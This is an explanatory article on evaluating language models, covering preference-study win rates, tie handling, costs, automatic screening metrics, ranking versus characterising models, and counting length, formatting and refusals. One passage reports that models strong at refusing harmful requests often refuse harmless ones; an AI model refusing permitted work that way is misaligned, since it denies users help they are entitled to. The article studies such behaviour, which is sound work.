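# Automatic metrics as a screen before human preference evaluation, and the difference between ranking a model and characterising it

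## Human preference studies and the cheap measurements made before them

A large language model writes text in response to a prompt, and many prompts have no single correct answer. If two models both write a usable wedding speech, a developer has to ask people which one they prefer. The usual method is human preference evaluation, in which raters see two models' answers to the same prompt and say which is better or call a tie. The best-known public example is Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote. Companies and universities also run private evaluations with paid raters.

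Human preference studies are slow and expensive, but a computer can count the words in ten thousand answers or detect their language in minutes. A screen is an inexpensive first measurement like these, which an evaluator uses to decide whether to run a human study, on which prompts, and how. *Déjà Vu* (Kreutzer, Briakou and colleagues, 2025), a paper on testing multilingual models, recommends taking such measurements before paying for human judgments.

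### From a prompt to a win rate

The evaluator collects answers from both models to the same set of prompts and shows the pairs to raters. Much of the evaluator's effort goes into hiding which model wrote each answer. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), the researchers labelled the two answers only A and B, reassigned the labels at random for every example, and told raters to ignore raw formatting marks such as the asterisks around bold text. In *Timeline-Bench* (2026), a study of AI video editing, 43 professional editors compared an AI agent's cut with a human one. The software accepted an editor's response only after both videos had played to the end at normal speed.

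Blinded evaluators may still be able to tell which model produced an output. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had experts compare models' work with that of human professionals on tasks such as reports and spreadsheets. They removed model names from the files but left the style unchanged, and they warn that experts may have guessed the source because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok.

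Suppose three raters compare two models' answers to each of 100 prompts, for 300 votes in all. Model A gets 135 votes, model B gets 105, and the other 60 are ties. The win rate is the share of comparisons a model wins, but researchers differ in how they count ties.

| Treatment of ties | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them in the total, credit nobody | 135/300 = 45% | 105/300 = 35% |
| Drop them | 135/240 = 56.25% | 105/240 = 43.75% |
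| Give each model half a vote | 165/300 = 55% | 135/300 = 45% |
| Credit them in full to the model in question | 195/300 = 65% | 165/300 = 55% |

Model A leads in every row. But model B's figure, reported alone, could be anywhere from 35% to 55% depending on the row, and 55% would make B look like the winner. The bottom row's measure is common when the opponent is a human professional and matching that person counts as success. *Timeline-Bench* uses a "win-or-tie rate" of this kind, and Patwardhan and colleagues report that 47.6% of the work by Claude Opus 4.1, their best performer, was better than or as good as the human version.

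The rule for counting ties does not always matter much. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026) computed one win rate from outright wins and another with partial credit for ties, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. The rule matters more when two models are close. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) recomputed the results of Chatbot Arena model pairs under several rules. At the tenth percentile of pairs, where the margin is small, the leader was 13.3 points above an even split when ties were dropped and 10.5 points above it when each tie counted as half a vote for each model.

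Raters also disagree with one another, so the evaluator needs a rule for combining their votes. *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025) takes the majority verdict of three raters on each item. *Timeline-Bench* averages all judgments within each task, then averages across tasks. A two-to-one split therefore counts as a full win under the majority rule and two thirds of a win under averaging.

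*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) questions whether a tie means that two models are equally good. In the three arena datasets it studied, 30–40% of votes were draws. A language model graded 3,000 of the queries for difficulty and subjectivity, and draws were 37% more likely on the easiest queries and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The gap between two models' overall ratings had almost no bearing on whether a vote ended in a draw. Lee, however, found that ties were more common between closely matched models, with a median tie rate of 21.1% among close pairs against 11.4% overall. This may be because Lee measured closeness from the votes between the two models themselves, while Tang and colleagues used ratings earned against all opponents, which may be a poorer guide to how a particular pair will compare. An evaluator who gets many ties should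 check whether the prompts were too easy before concluding that the models are equal.

### What the votes cost

Human preference studies are expensive partly because it takes many votes to distinguish a small lead from luck. By Lee's formula, an evaluator needs about 730 votes, excluding ties, to reliably detect a 56% win rate.

The cost of a human preference judgment depends on who makes it. The 428 raters in *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* earned $16 an hour. They were native English speakers in the United States with at least a bachelor's degree, a group that is fairly easy to recruit online. *GDPval* tested models on professional work, which needs expert judges, and a single comparison took an expert more than an hour on average. The design called for nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 comparisons per model. If the expert handles each comparison separately, that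 is around a year of full-time work for one person.

A rater who can judge Portuguese answers usually can't judge Korean ones, so a developer whose model serves thirty languages needs close to thirty studies. For *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) collected human ratings of answers in 47 language varieties. They recruited native speakers from the regions concerned, screened them with tests and trained one or two expert annotators per language. The 81,014 annotations they collected cover only 6,423 pairs of answers, or about 137 per language variety. That many pairs would separate two models in a single language only if one were clearly better.

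Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompts*, compare the cost of human and automatic evaluation of translations. Their raters marked individual errors, which is slower than choosing the better of two texts, so their cost figures apply only roughly to preference studies. For 10,000 translated segments, one pass by professional linguists would take about 3,500 hours and cost $48,920. Native speakers without training in translation would cost about $6,500. Automatic evaluation of the same segments cost between $20 and $1,720, depending on the language models used. Popov and colleagues add that these totals understate the gap, because an evaluator must repeat much of the recruiting, training and quality control for each new language pair.

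### Three kinds of automatic measurement

People use the phrase "automatic metric" for several things that behave quite differently.

A descriptive signal measures a property of the output without rating overall quality. The simplest example is average length, such as 310 words per answer for model A and 180 for model B.

A quality metric is a score meant to represent overall quality. The classic example is BLEU, which counts how many short word sequences a machine translation shares with a human translation. Newer translation metrics, such as COMET, are neural networks trained to predict the scores human raters would give.

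An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score answers or pick the better of two. Kreutzer and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge, giving it the user's instruction, two answers and four rules: a good answer is in the right language, completes the request, is correct and makes sense, and reads fluently. GPT-4o then had to write a short comparison and finish with A, B or TIE.

A judge of this sort produces the same kind of data as a human rater, so it is easy to mistake for one, but how well the two agree varies a lot between studies. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compared a judge with one native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese, on roughly 100 examples per language. When neither called a tie, the judge and the speaker picked the same winner 88–93% of the time, so nearly all their disagreement was over what counts as a tie. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), a GPT-4.1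 judge called ties on only 4.25% of single-turn queries, far less often than human voters do in arena data. Ties alone can therefore make a judge's win rate differ from a human win rate, and the table above shows how large their effect can be.

A higher score from a quality metric or judge is supposed to be better, but a descriptive signal has no better or worse direction until someone sets a standard for it. Model A's extra 130 words might be a worked example that the user needed, or they might be padding. Varied wording is welcome in a set of short stories but a nuisance in a set of safety instructions. Even toxicity depends on the request, since a historian who asks what a propaganda leaflet said wants an accurate quotation. The people who will use the model or be responsible for it have to set the standard. If they require every answer to be in the user's language, for instance, a count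 of answers in other languages becomes a test that the model can pass or fail.

Evaluators can turn a descriptive measurement into a quality metric without noticing. For example, an evaluator who calls model A's answers "richer" because they have more words has assumed that longer answers are better without checking whether anyone prefers them.

### The recommendation to measure first

Kreutzer and colleagues, who work at Cohere and Google, criticise developers of multilingual models for mostly reporting average scores, which don't show how two models' outputs differ. They argue that these developers should adopt the practices of machine translation researchers, who have long had tools for comparing two systems example by example.

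Before running a human evaluation, they suggest, an evaluator can look at five kinds of auxiliary measurement. Length statistics show how long the answers are, and diversity scores show how much the wording varies within a set of answers. Bias detectors include toxicity classifiers, which estimate how likely a text is to come across as abusive. Language confusion statistics count answers wholly or partly in a language the user did not ask for. Edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another, so a small distance between two models' answers means the answers are nearly the same. By the distinction above, all five are descriptive signals, although evaluators often already have firm views about toxicity and wrong-language answers.

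Kreutzer and colleagues give two reasons for taking these measurements. They show broad trends in how the models differ, and they can expose biases, such as verbosity, that "could influence both human and automatic pairwise evaluations". The second reason is more important. If raters prefer longer answers and model A writes nearly twice as much, some of model A's wins may come from length alone, and the win rate won't show this. Checking the result with an LLM judge that has the same preference doesn't help much, because it will agree with the raters for the wrong reason. Counting words beforehand at least makes the evaluator aware of the possible bias.

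They write that the five signals do not explain the differences between models as fully as people might, and they cite Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam on the difference between choosing the best model and describing how good it is. In the recommendation that ends the passage, they call for qualitative error analysis and results broken down by category, and do not mention the signals.

The evidence behind the advice is thin. The accompanying experiment breaks down two models' win rates, as judged by GPT-4o, by prompt length and topic. It includes none of the five signals and no human votes. It shows that an average can hide large differences between kinds of prompt, but it does not test whether differences in length or diversity predict what raters will prefer, or whether planning a study around these signals improves the study. The case for measuring first rests on good sense and on the fact that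 the measurements take a few minutes of computing, while a human study takes weeks of paid reading.

### Directing a study and removing models from it

An evaluator can do two different jobs with the results of a screen, and they carry different risks.

It is safer to use automatic metrics to direct a human study that will happen anyway. If two models' answers to a third of the prompts are nearly identical by edit distance, raters will mostly judge those pairs as ties, and their time is better spent on other prompts. If one model answers a tenth of its Korean prompts in English, the evaluator can report that without paying Korean speakers to discover it. *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?* (Zouhar, Cui and Sachan, 2025) tests a systematic version of this selection on human scores from past machine translation competitions. When the study selected the items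 on which the models' outputs or automatic scores differed most, about 70% of the human annotation was enough to reach the same ranking of models.

The other use of automatic scores is to remove models from the study. A developer with eight candidate versions and money to compare only two must cut six, and automatic scores are the obvious way to choose which. Mistakes here are much harder to catch than mistakes in directing a study, where people's votes may still show that something is off. A model cut too early gets no votes, so nobody finds out that people would have liked it best.

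Removing a model also requires knowing whether a higher or lower score is better, which is why quality metrics and judges are used for this more often than word counts. But their scores can be wrong about which model is better, in ways that favour particular models. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) published automatic scores for the annual machine translation competition in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*. They warned that the ranking might favour systems that generate several translations and use an automatic score to choose among them, and said that the human ranking would replace it. A descriptive measurement can justify removing a model only if someone has set a requirement in advance. For example, if a customer-service model must answer in the customer's language at least 99% of the time, it is fair to drop one that does so 90% of the time, whatever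 raters might have thought of its prose.

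## First step: decide whether the aim is to choose a model or to describe it

Before computing anything, an evaluator has to decide what the results are for. A hospital choosing software to draft patient letters needs a ranking, which orders the available models by a single score so that it can pick the best. A company that built one of those models needs to know which letters its model gets wrong, and for that it needs a characterisation, which describes what the model does well and badly, on which inputs and how often.

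Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2023) distinguish between "selecting the best model and characterizing how good this model really is" in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, a survey of how researchers evaluate computer-written text such as translations and summaries. They argue that the methods of the time served the first aim, although finding serious faults requires the second. The same sentence appears in their 2022 preprint, which came out before ChatGPT, so most of their evidence comes from older systems.

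### The case against relying on one score

A benchmark is a fixed set of test examples with a scoring rule. According to Gehrmann and colleagues, topping one means only that the model performs best on the majority of the examples. When scores are averaged, a model can come top without doing even that. Suppose model A scores 90, 50 and 50 on three summaries and model B scores 60, 55 and 55. A has the higher average, 63 against 57, but is worse on two of the three summaries.

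The test examples may also differ from what users send. Researchers usually build a test set by holding back a random part of the data they collected, so the test set has the same gaps as the collection. Gehrmann and colleagues scored 33 summarisation models on the usual news articles and on newer ones about COVID-19, and the models consistently did worse on the COVID-19 articles.

Chatbot Arena also has a slant. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) sorted 135,634 of the site's 2025 votes by topic and found that about 30% of the prompts concerned programming. More than 1,000 prompts were only a greeting, such as "hi there", and voters still named a winner in 79% of these.

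Rare failures barely change the total score on any such set. If a model gives dangerous advice once in 200 answers, fixing the fault raises its share of acceptable answers by half a percentage point.

Different aspects of quality can also vary independently. In data from a 2004 summarisation competition, raters' scores for language quality hardly correlated with their scores for how much of the source's meaning a summary covered, although summaries did need decent language to reach high coverage. A system with a middling total might therefore produce well-written summaries that omit the main points, or clumsy summaries that include them. Gehrmann and colleagues conclude that a single number cannot fully characterise a system.

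In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this premise on recent models. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. For capabilities such as knowledge and reasoning, the rankings largely agreed. A knowledge benchmark predicted the ranking on a reasoning benchmark about as well as on another knowledge benchmark, so summarising these capabilities in one number loses little information. The exception was summarisation, one of the tasks Gehrmann and colleagues had in mind.

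Safety benchmarks, by contrast, often ranked the models in largely unrelated orders, even when two benchmarks measured the same concept, such as bias. Models that scored well on refusing harmful requests tended to score badly on answering harmless ones. Averaging these two scores could give the same middling result to a model that refuses everything and a model that refuses nothing.

So the premise holds for some aspects of quality and fails for others. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that even the agreement among capability benchmarks may partly reflect a general ability that raises all scores together. They also found that two benchmarks were more likely to agree if both used an LLM judge than if both measured the same concept. Evaluators should therefore not treat agreement among several judge-based scores as independent confirmation.

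From these premises, Gehrmann and colleagues infer that finding a model's failures takes a different kind of evaluation from choosing the best model. Somebody has to read outputs, sort the errors into types and count them. They cite a study of automatic summaries of medical research, in which about half the summaries did not correctly report the treatment's effect. A metric that counts shared phrases would give nearly the same score to a summary saying that a drug reduced deaths and one saying that it did not.

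This conclusion is a little stronger than the premises support. An evaluator who ranks two models on varied prompts and reads some of the losing answers will also find failures. But those failures won't be visible in the total score, and prompts chosen to rank the models will include few of the unusual cases where a model is most likely to fail.

### What researchers reported in 2021

Gehrmann and colleagues also checked how far their own field was from this ideal by reading 66 papers from three 2021 language technology conferences and recording which evaluation practices each followed. The denominators differ because some practices did not apply to every paper.

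| Practice | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ran a human evaluation | 48 of 66 | 73% |
| Discussed limitations of the proposed method | 19 of 65 | 29% |
| Analysed errors or demonstrated failures | 15 of 66 | 23% |
| Reported results separately for subgroups | 13 of 66 | 20% |
| Estimated the effect size and ran a power analysis | 0 of 48 | 0% |

A power analysis estimates how many judgments a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. None of the 48 papers with a human evaluation included a power analysis, and most used the customary 100 items. About half of the papers claimed in their abstracts to have improved overall quality, which they had not evaluated. The counts overstate good practice, because any significance test or error analysis was counted, however poor.

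These figures are five years old and describe academic papers, so they are weak evidence of what AI companies do today. But they suggest that money was not the main obstacle to characterisation. Nearly three quarters of the papers included human judgments, which are the expensive part, while fewer than a quarter reported what was wrong with the existing outputs.

### How a description yields a ranking

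Suppose raters compare models A and B and always name a winner. Model A wins 60% of the comparisons on chat prompts and 30% of those on mathematics prompts. If the test set is 80% chat and 20% mathematics, A's overall win rate is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30% = 54%, and A ranks first. For a tutoring company whose students send 40% chat prompts and 60% mathematics prompts, A's win rate would be 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 30% = 42%, so the company should choose B.

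If *m* is the share of mathematics, A's win rate in per cent is 60 − 30*m*, which falls to 50 when *m* is one third. Every user can find the better model by checking which side of one third they are on. A description plus a user's weights therefore yields a ranking, but the ranking does not yield the description, because many different models would have produced the same 54%:

| A's win rate on chat | A's win rate on mathematics | Overall, 20% mathematics | Overall, 60% mathematics |
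|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 54% | 42% |
| 54% | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| 50% | 70% | 54% | 62% |
| 65% | 10% | 54% | 32% |

The tutoring company can't tell from the 54% which row it is in, and the right choice depends on the row.

Real models show the same pattern. When Kreutzer and colleagues broke down results by topic, using GPT-4o as the judge, Aya Expanse 8B beat Qwen2.5 7B in every category except the one for mathematics, machine learning and puzzles, where Qwen had a clear advantage. In the arena votes that Jung and colleagues studied, minimax-m1 came 19th overall but first in mathematics, with 138 wins and 30 losses. None of the eight Claude models made the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing and analysis.

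Kreutzer and colleagues also show how the choice of average affects a leaderboard. They took the five best pretrained models on a leaderboard for European languages and ranked them again by task and by how many people speak the language. The tasks were GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The table gives three of the models. Each cell shows the rank on average, then on GSM8K, then on MMLU.

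| Languages | Qwen2-7B | Mixtral-8x7B | Mistral-Nemo 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 / 1 / 2 | 2 / 2 / 1 | 3 / 3 / 3 |
| Over 50 million speakers | 1 / 1 / 2 | 2 / 2 / 1 | 3 / 3 / 3 |
| 10 to 50 million | 1 / 1 / 3 | 3 / 3 / 1 | 2 / 2 / 2 |
| Under 10 million | 1 / 1 / 4 | 4 / 4 / 3 | 2 / 2 / 1 |

The choice between Qwen2-7B and Mixtral-8x7B depends on the task. Qwen leads on mathematics and Mixtral on general knowledge in every group of languages. How they compare with the other models depends on the language group, and Mixtral's average rank falls from second to fourth as the languages get smaller. Someone who wants general knowledge in Latvian or Slovenian might do best with Mistral-Nemo, which is third in every column of the overall ranking. The table gives only ranks, though, so some of these changes may come from tiny differences in score.

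A win rate for each category is still a comparison with one opponent. If model A wins 60% of chat comparisons, both models may be excellent or both may be poor. Jung and colleagues had two language models check the answers to arena mathematics prompts and kept the cases where the checkers agreed. Both competing answers were correct in 67% of these cases, and voters still picked a winner in 56% of the cases where both were correct. The tutoring company would want to know how often each model gets the sum right, which a win rate doesn't measure. A full characterisation needs figures that don't depend on the other model.

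### Whose preferences the ranking serves

A buyer may object that a description is unnecessary because the hospital will sign one contract and has to choose one model. Gehrmann and colleagues grant that a ranking is easy to act on, since the buyer can take the model at the top. A single weighted score is enough if the hospital knows its own mix of prompts and has scores for that mix, but public leaderboards use weights chosen by someone else.

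*Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020) puts this in economic terms, where utility is the benefit a consumer gets from a good. It treats the leaderboard as a consumer that benefits only from a model's rank, and compares it with a practitioner who also cares about speed, size, cost, fairness and robustness to unusual inputs. Where their utilities differ, the leaderboard is a poor guide for the practitioner.

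They find several such gaps between a model's leaderboard rank and its value to practitioners. Every practitioner benefits from a small gain in accuracy, but the gain has no value on a leaderboard unless it moves the model up a place. Most leaderboards leave out running costs, so the top model may be too large for a practitioner to use. Suppose a very simple system scores 78% on some task, a moderately complex one 81% and the best one 92%. Many people would welcome a light model that scores 85%, but it wouldn't reach the top of the leaderboard.

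Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend that leaderboards publish figures such as model size and response time so that users can discard unsuitable models and rank the rest by their own weights. Jung and colleagues have since built a version that lets users select and weight categories of arena prompts and see how the ranking changes.

The weights given to component benchmarks matter less when one model is ahead on nearly all of them, and an evaluator can check this by changing the weights. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) reports such a check on scores for how models affect their users. Weighting every benchmark equally changed parts of the order, but one model kept its advantage on the measures of harm whichever single benchmark was removed. A buyer with a result that stable can choose a model without a detailed description of it.

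The buyer's objection has two further weak points. A ranking has a winner even when every model it ranks is unfit for the job, so the hospital may need to buy none of them. The winner may also be inconsistent. *CreditAudit* (2026) points out that leaderboards typically test a model under only a few prompt settings, so they give little idea of how reliably it behaves when people use it in other ways.

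A rank is even less useful to a developer who wants to improve a model. *What Can a Leaderboard Certify?* (2026) studied AI agents that write reviews of biomedical literature. The researchers' own system ranked in the middle on overall score, but scores for separate abilities showed that it was weak at retrieving papers. After they replaced the retrieval component, its retrieval score came within 0.001 of that of the rival system they compared it with.

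### Whether rankings hold on new data

The best defence of rankings is that they can be more reliable than the scores behind them. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet one, but the order of the models hardly changed.

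On ImageNet, a model's accuracy on the new test set was roughly 1.11 times its accuracy on the original, minus 20.2 percentage points. A rule of this form lowers every score but keeps the models in the same order. ResNet-152, for example, fell from 78.3% to 67.0% and ranked 21st both times. Its original score was 11 points too high as a description of how well it recognises images, but someone who used that score to choose it over a lower-ranked model would probably have chosen correctly.

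The ranking changed somewhat at the very top, where a buyer would look. The first model dropped to third and the fourth rose to first, but both scored 72.2% on the new images, so a buyer would have got the same score from either.

In the essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues from findings like these that model rankings carry over to new data but absolute scores do not. When researchers trained the main image models from scratch on ImageNot, a dataset made to be as unlike ImageNet as possible except in size, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Hardt therefore calls rankings "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks". On Hardt's view, Gehrmann and colleagues want evaluators to report the less dependable part of the evidence.

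Language models do many tasks, and Hardt says that the stability of the ImageNet years does not extend to benchmarks that combine tasks. Adding weak models to a popular multi-task benchmark can change the order of the strongest models.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, measured how closely 24 benchmarks agreed on the ranking of 61 language models. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Tau averaged 0.52 between benchmarks, so two benchmarks disagreed about which model was better for roughly one pair of models in four. When the researchers first gave every model the same extra training for each benchmark, the average rose to 0.76, or about one disagreement in eight pairs. They suggest that much of the original disagreement arose because some models had seen more material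 like the test during training.

That finding helps a buyer who plans to train the chosen model further on their own data. The lower level of agreement applies to a buyer who will use the model without further training. The study also covered only models of up to 14 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

Rankings of language models are steadier when the task stays the same. *LLMEval-Fair* (2025) drew three separate samples of 1,000 questions from its question bank and found that the models kept their relative positions. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public authorities, tried three wordings of the instruction for one summarisation task. More specific wording raised every model's score, but the rankings remained correlated, and most rank changes occurred among mid-range models with nearly equal scores. The paper recommends reading rankings as broad tiers.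 *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) similarly gives each model a range of ranks.

The replicability defence is therefore sound for an evaluator who will use the model on the kind of prompts in the test, but not for the tutoring company in the example above, whose mix of prompts is different.

The work by Zhang and colleagues also raises a problem for describing a model. Even benchmarks of the same type ranked models differently, with an average tau of 0.54 among nine tests of language understanding and a tau of 0.55 between two tests of mathematics. *BenchBrowser* (2026) found cases in which the order of models reversed on other test items for the same skill. Model A's 30% on one set of mathematics prompts may therefore be a poor guide to its win rate on the students' questions. A user who weights the categories in a description assumes that the prompts in each category resemble their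 own, and should read some of those prompts before relying on the result.

### How finely to describe a model

A ranking is complete once the models are in order, but a description can always be made more detailed. Results for mathematics, for example, can be split into algebra and geometry, algebra into easy and hard problems, and each of those into thirty languages. Gehrmann and colleagues set a long-term goal of stating exactly what to expect from a model on a given input, though they acknowledge that the range of possible failures is very large and that no evaluation will be perfect.

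In practice, narrow categories contain too few votes to describe each model precisely. Jung and colleagues sorted the arena prompts into 53 medium-sized categories and 400 small ones. With 53 models and two in each vote, a model has on average about 97 votes in a medium category and 13 in a small one. For a model that wins half its votes, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points in a medium category and 27 in a small one. The researchers tried between 100 and 600 small categories, and two models' likely ranges overlapped more often as the number of categories increased.

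In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on arena votes to read a prompt and give every competing model a strength score for that prompt, rather than using fixed categories. If *a* and *b* are the scores of two models, the first should win with probability 1/(1 + e^(*b* − *a*)), so a lead of 0.4 means a win rate of about 60%. The method can rank models for a single prompt or for any collection of prompts. Because it predicts votes, it shows which model people would probably prefer, but not whether either answer is good.

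Frick and colleagues used these predictions to send each prompt to a suitable model, and in January 2025 the combined system ranked first on Chatbot Arena. This partly answers Zhang and colleagues' objection that developers can't build a separate model for every kind of user. A company can instead combine existing models if it knows what each one is good at. *Toward Collective Model Intelligence* (2026) proposes this use for its profiles of models' strengths and failures.

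It makes sense to stop adding detail when more of it could not change what anyone does. In the example with chat and mathematics, splitting mathematics into algebra and geometry is worthwhile if model A wins at one and loses at the other, and if some users send mostly one of them. If A loses at both by similar margins, the split only makes each figure less certain. A user may still want to know about severe failures, such as dangerous medical advice, that are too rare to affect the choice between two models, because they determine what safeguards the chosen model needs.

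### What each aim requires of the screen

An evaluator who only needs to choose between two models should sample prompts in roughly the proportions that users will send them. Once both models meet the requirements set in advance, only the differences between them matter. If their answers are about equally long, for instance, length can't affect the choice. The evaluator can stop measuring once no further result could change the decision.

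An evaluator who wants to describe a model also has to record the faults it shares with other models. If two models each answer 5% of Korean prompts in English, the difference between them is zero, but Korean users will still want to know. Absolute figures also change with the wording and source of the prompts, as the work on images and on German summaries showed, so each figure should include a note on the prompts used. Gehrmann and colleagues propose an evaluation report of this kind.

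Describing a model also requires a different sample of prompts than choosing one. A sample that matches real use will include very few rare or risky cases, so the evaluator should add more of them, report each category separately and apply users' weights to the categories afterwards.

The number of prompts limits what the evaluator can say about rare failures. If *n* independently chosen prompts produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For example, if a model answers none of 300 Korean prompts in English, its true rate of English answers could still be as high as about 1%, or about 6% if only 50 prompts were tested.

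Many evaluators have to choose a model now and describe it later. They should label every prompt with its topic and language before they run the screen. This takes little effort and lets them calculate results for any mixture of users afterwards.

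## Measuring length, formatting, diversity and overlap between outputs

After labelling the prompts, the evaluator collects answers from both models and saves them with the settings that produced them, including temperature, which controls how random each word choice is. At temperature 0 a model should give almost the same answer every time, but services do not always apply the setting. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) requested temperature 0 from 105 models, and for 47 of them the answers varied as much as before. An evaluator should therefore send a few prompts several times to see how much the answers vary.

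### Length

Both models answer the same prompts, so the evaluator can subtract one model's word count from the other's for each prompt. An invented example with five prompts shows why this is better than comparing average word counts.

| Prompt | Model A, words | Model B, words | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the capital of Peru | 60 | 5 | +55 |
| Translate one sentence | 50 | 20 | +30 |
| Explain inflation | 220 | 180 | +40 |
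| Draft a wedding speech | 400 | 380 | +20 |
| Write a 1,000-word story | 320 | 965 | −645 |
| Mean | 210 | 310 | −100 |

Model A wrote more than model B on four of the five prompts, and the median difference is 30 words in the same direction. Model B has the higher mean only because of the story, where model A stopped far short of the requested length. With several hundred prompts, the evaluator can plot the differences or list the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for each type of prompt. If many answers end at almost exactly the same length, they have probably hit a cap on output, and the evaluator should raise the cap and collect them again.

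A long answer is padded only if a shorter one would have been adequate. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) wrote the shortest adequate answer to each of 304 English prompts and counted how many extra characters each model used. They counted this excess as zero if the model's answer was shorter than theirs. For the freezing point of water in Celsius, "0" is enough, so a 147-character answer has an excess of 146. They took the median excess for each of three types of prompt and averaged the three medians. Across 76 models, the results ranged from 22.7 characters for GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the oldest, to 1,427 for GLM-4.5.

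| Model | Unclear or empty messages | Short factual questions | One-line coding tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 | 97 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 27 | 263 | 4 | 98 |
| GPT-5 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 | 100.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 391 | 195.5 | 1,033 | 539.8 |

The three models in the middle rows have nearly the same average but are wordy on different kinds of prompts. GPT-5 added almost nothing to a factual answer but wrote at length when a user typed only "42" or "help", while Grok 4.1 Fast did roughly the opposite.

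These models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones tended to be slightly wordier, but the correlation with release date was only 0.21. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites a much steeper trend from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch estimated in 2025 that average output on benchmark questions was growing about 2.2-fold a year, and fivefold for reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. Borisov and colleagues left out this reasoning text wherever the provider reported it separately, which may explain part of the difference between the two trends. For a preference study, the evaluator should count only the text that raters will see.

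Two models given the same length instruction can still write answers of different lengths. In *RECOM* (2026), five open models instructed to answer in under 50 words averaged from 11.9 to 32.8 words per answer.

Software often reports length in tokens, the pieces into which a model's tokeniser splits text. Different tokenisers give different counts for the same sentence, so Borisov and colleagues counted characters instead. Character counts work within one language, but no common unit allows a fair comparison between languages.

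| Unit | English: Thank you | Chinese: 谢谢 | Korean: 감사합니다 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words separated by spaces | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Characters | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| Bytes in the UTF-8 encoding | 9 | 6 | 15 |

English is longest in characters and Korean is longest in bytes. Many tokenisers start from bytes and merge frequent sequences into single tokens. If the tokeniser's training data contained little Korean, it learns few Korean merges and splits Korean text into many small pieces. A 300-token answer in Korean may therefore contain less information than a 300-token answer in English.

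Raw character counts are not comparable between languages, so the evaluator can calculate the ratio of the two models' counts within each language and compare the ratios. For example, model A might write 1.5 times as many characters as model B in English and 1.1 times as many in Korean.

### Formatting and refusals

Chat models usually format their answers in Markdown, in which a line starting with "#" is a heading, a line starting with "-" is a list item, and double asterisks mark bold text. A short script can count these marks. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) counted bold text, lists, headings, emoji and code blocks in 137,113 comparisons from a French chatbot arena. Long answers have room for more of these features, so the evaluator should report both the share of answers with each feature and the number per 100 words. For example, an answer with eight list items in 400 words has the same density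 as one with two in 100 words.

It's better to count each formatting feature separately than to combine them into one count. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) used automatic methods to describe how the "preview" and "stable" versions of a model differed. The preview version used more headings and tables, but one method gave the difference in headings and sections a frequency of 87.4% and the difference in tables only 11.4%. A combined count would mostly reflect the headings.

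These counts can be wrong for simple reasons. The "#" sign also starts a comment in Python, so the script should remove code blocks before counting headings. Dialogue in French and Spanish often begins with a dash, which a poorly written script will count as a list item. A line such as "Step 1: Preheat the oven" works as a heading but has no Markdown symbol to count. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) argues that models told to avoid Markdown express the same structure with em dashes. If so, a developer who bans lists and sees the count fall to zero may still have list-like prose.

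Refusals need a separate count because they distort the other metrics. Suppose model A refuses 10% of prompts in 20 words each and writes 300 words otherwise. Its mean length is 0.9 × 300 + 0.1 × 20 = 272 words, the same as the mean for a model that never refuses and always writes 272 words.

The easiest way to find refusals is to search for phrases such as "I can't". This misses refusals in unexpected wording or other languages, as well as answers that change the subject or help with only half the request. It also wrongly flags sentences such as "I can't recommend this restaurant enough". The evaluator can correct the count by reading a sample. Suppose the search flags 40 of 500 answers, and 36 are real refusals. The evaluator then reads 92 randomly chosen unflagged answers and finds two more. That suggests about 10 missed refusals among all 460 unflagged answers, so the estimated total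 is 46, or 9.2% instead of the original 8%.

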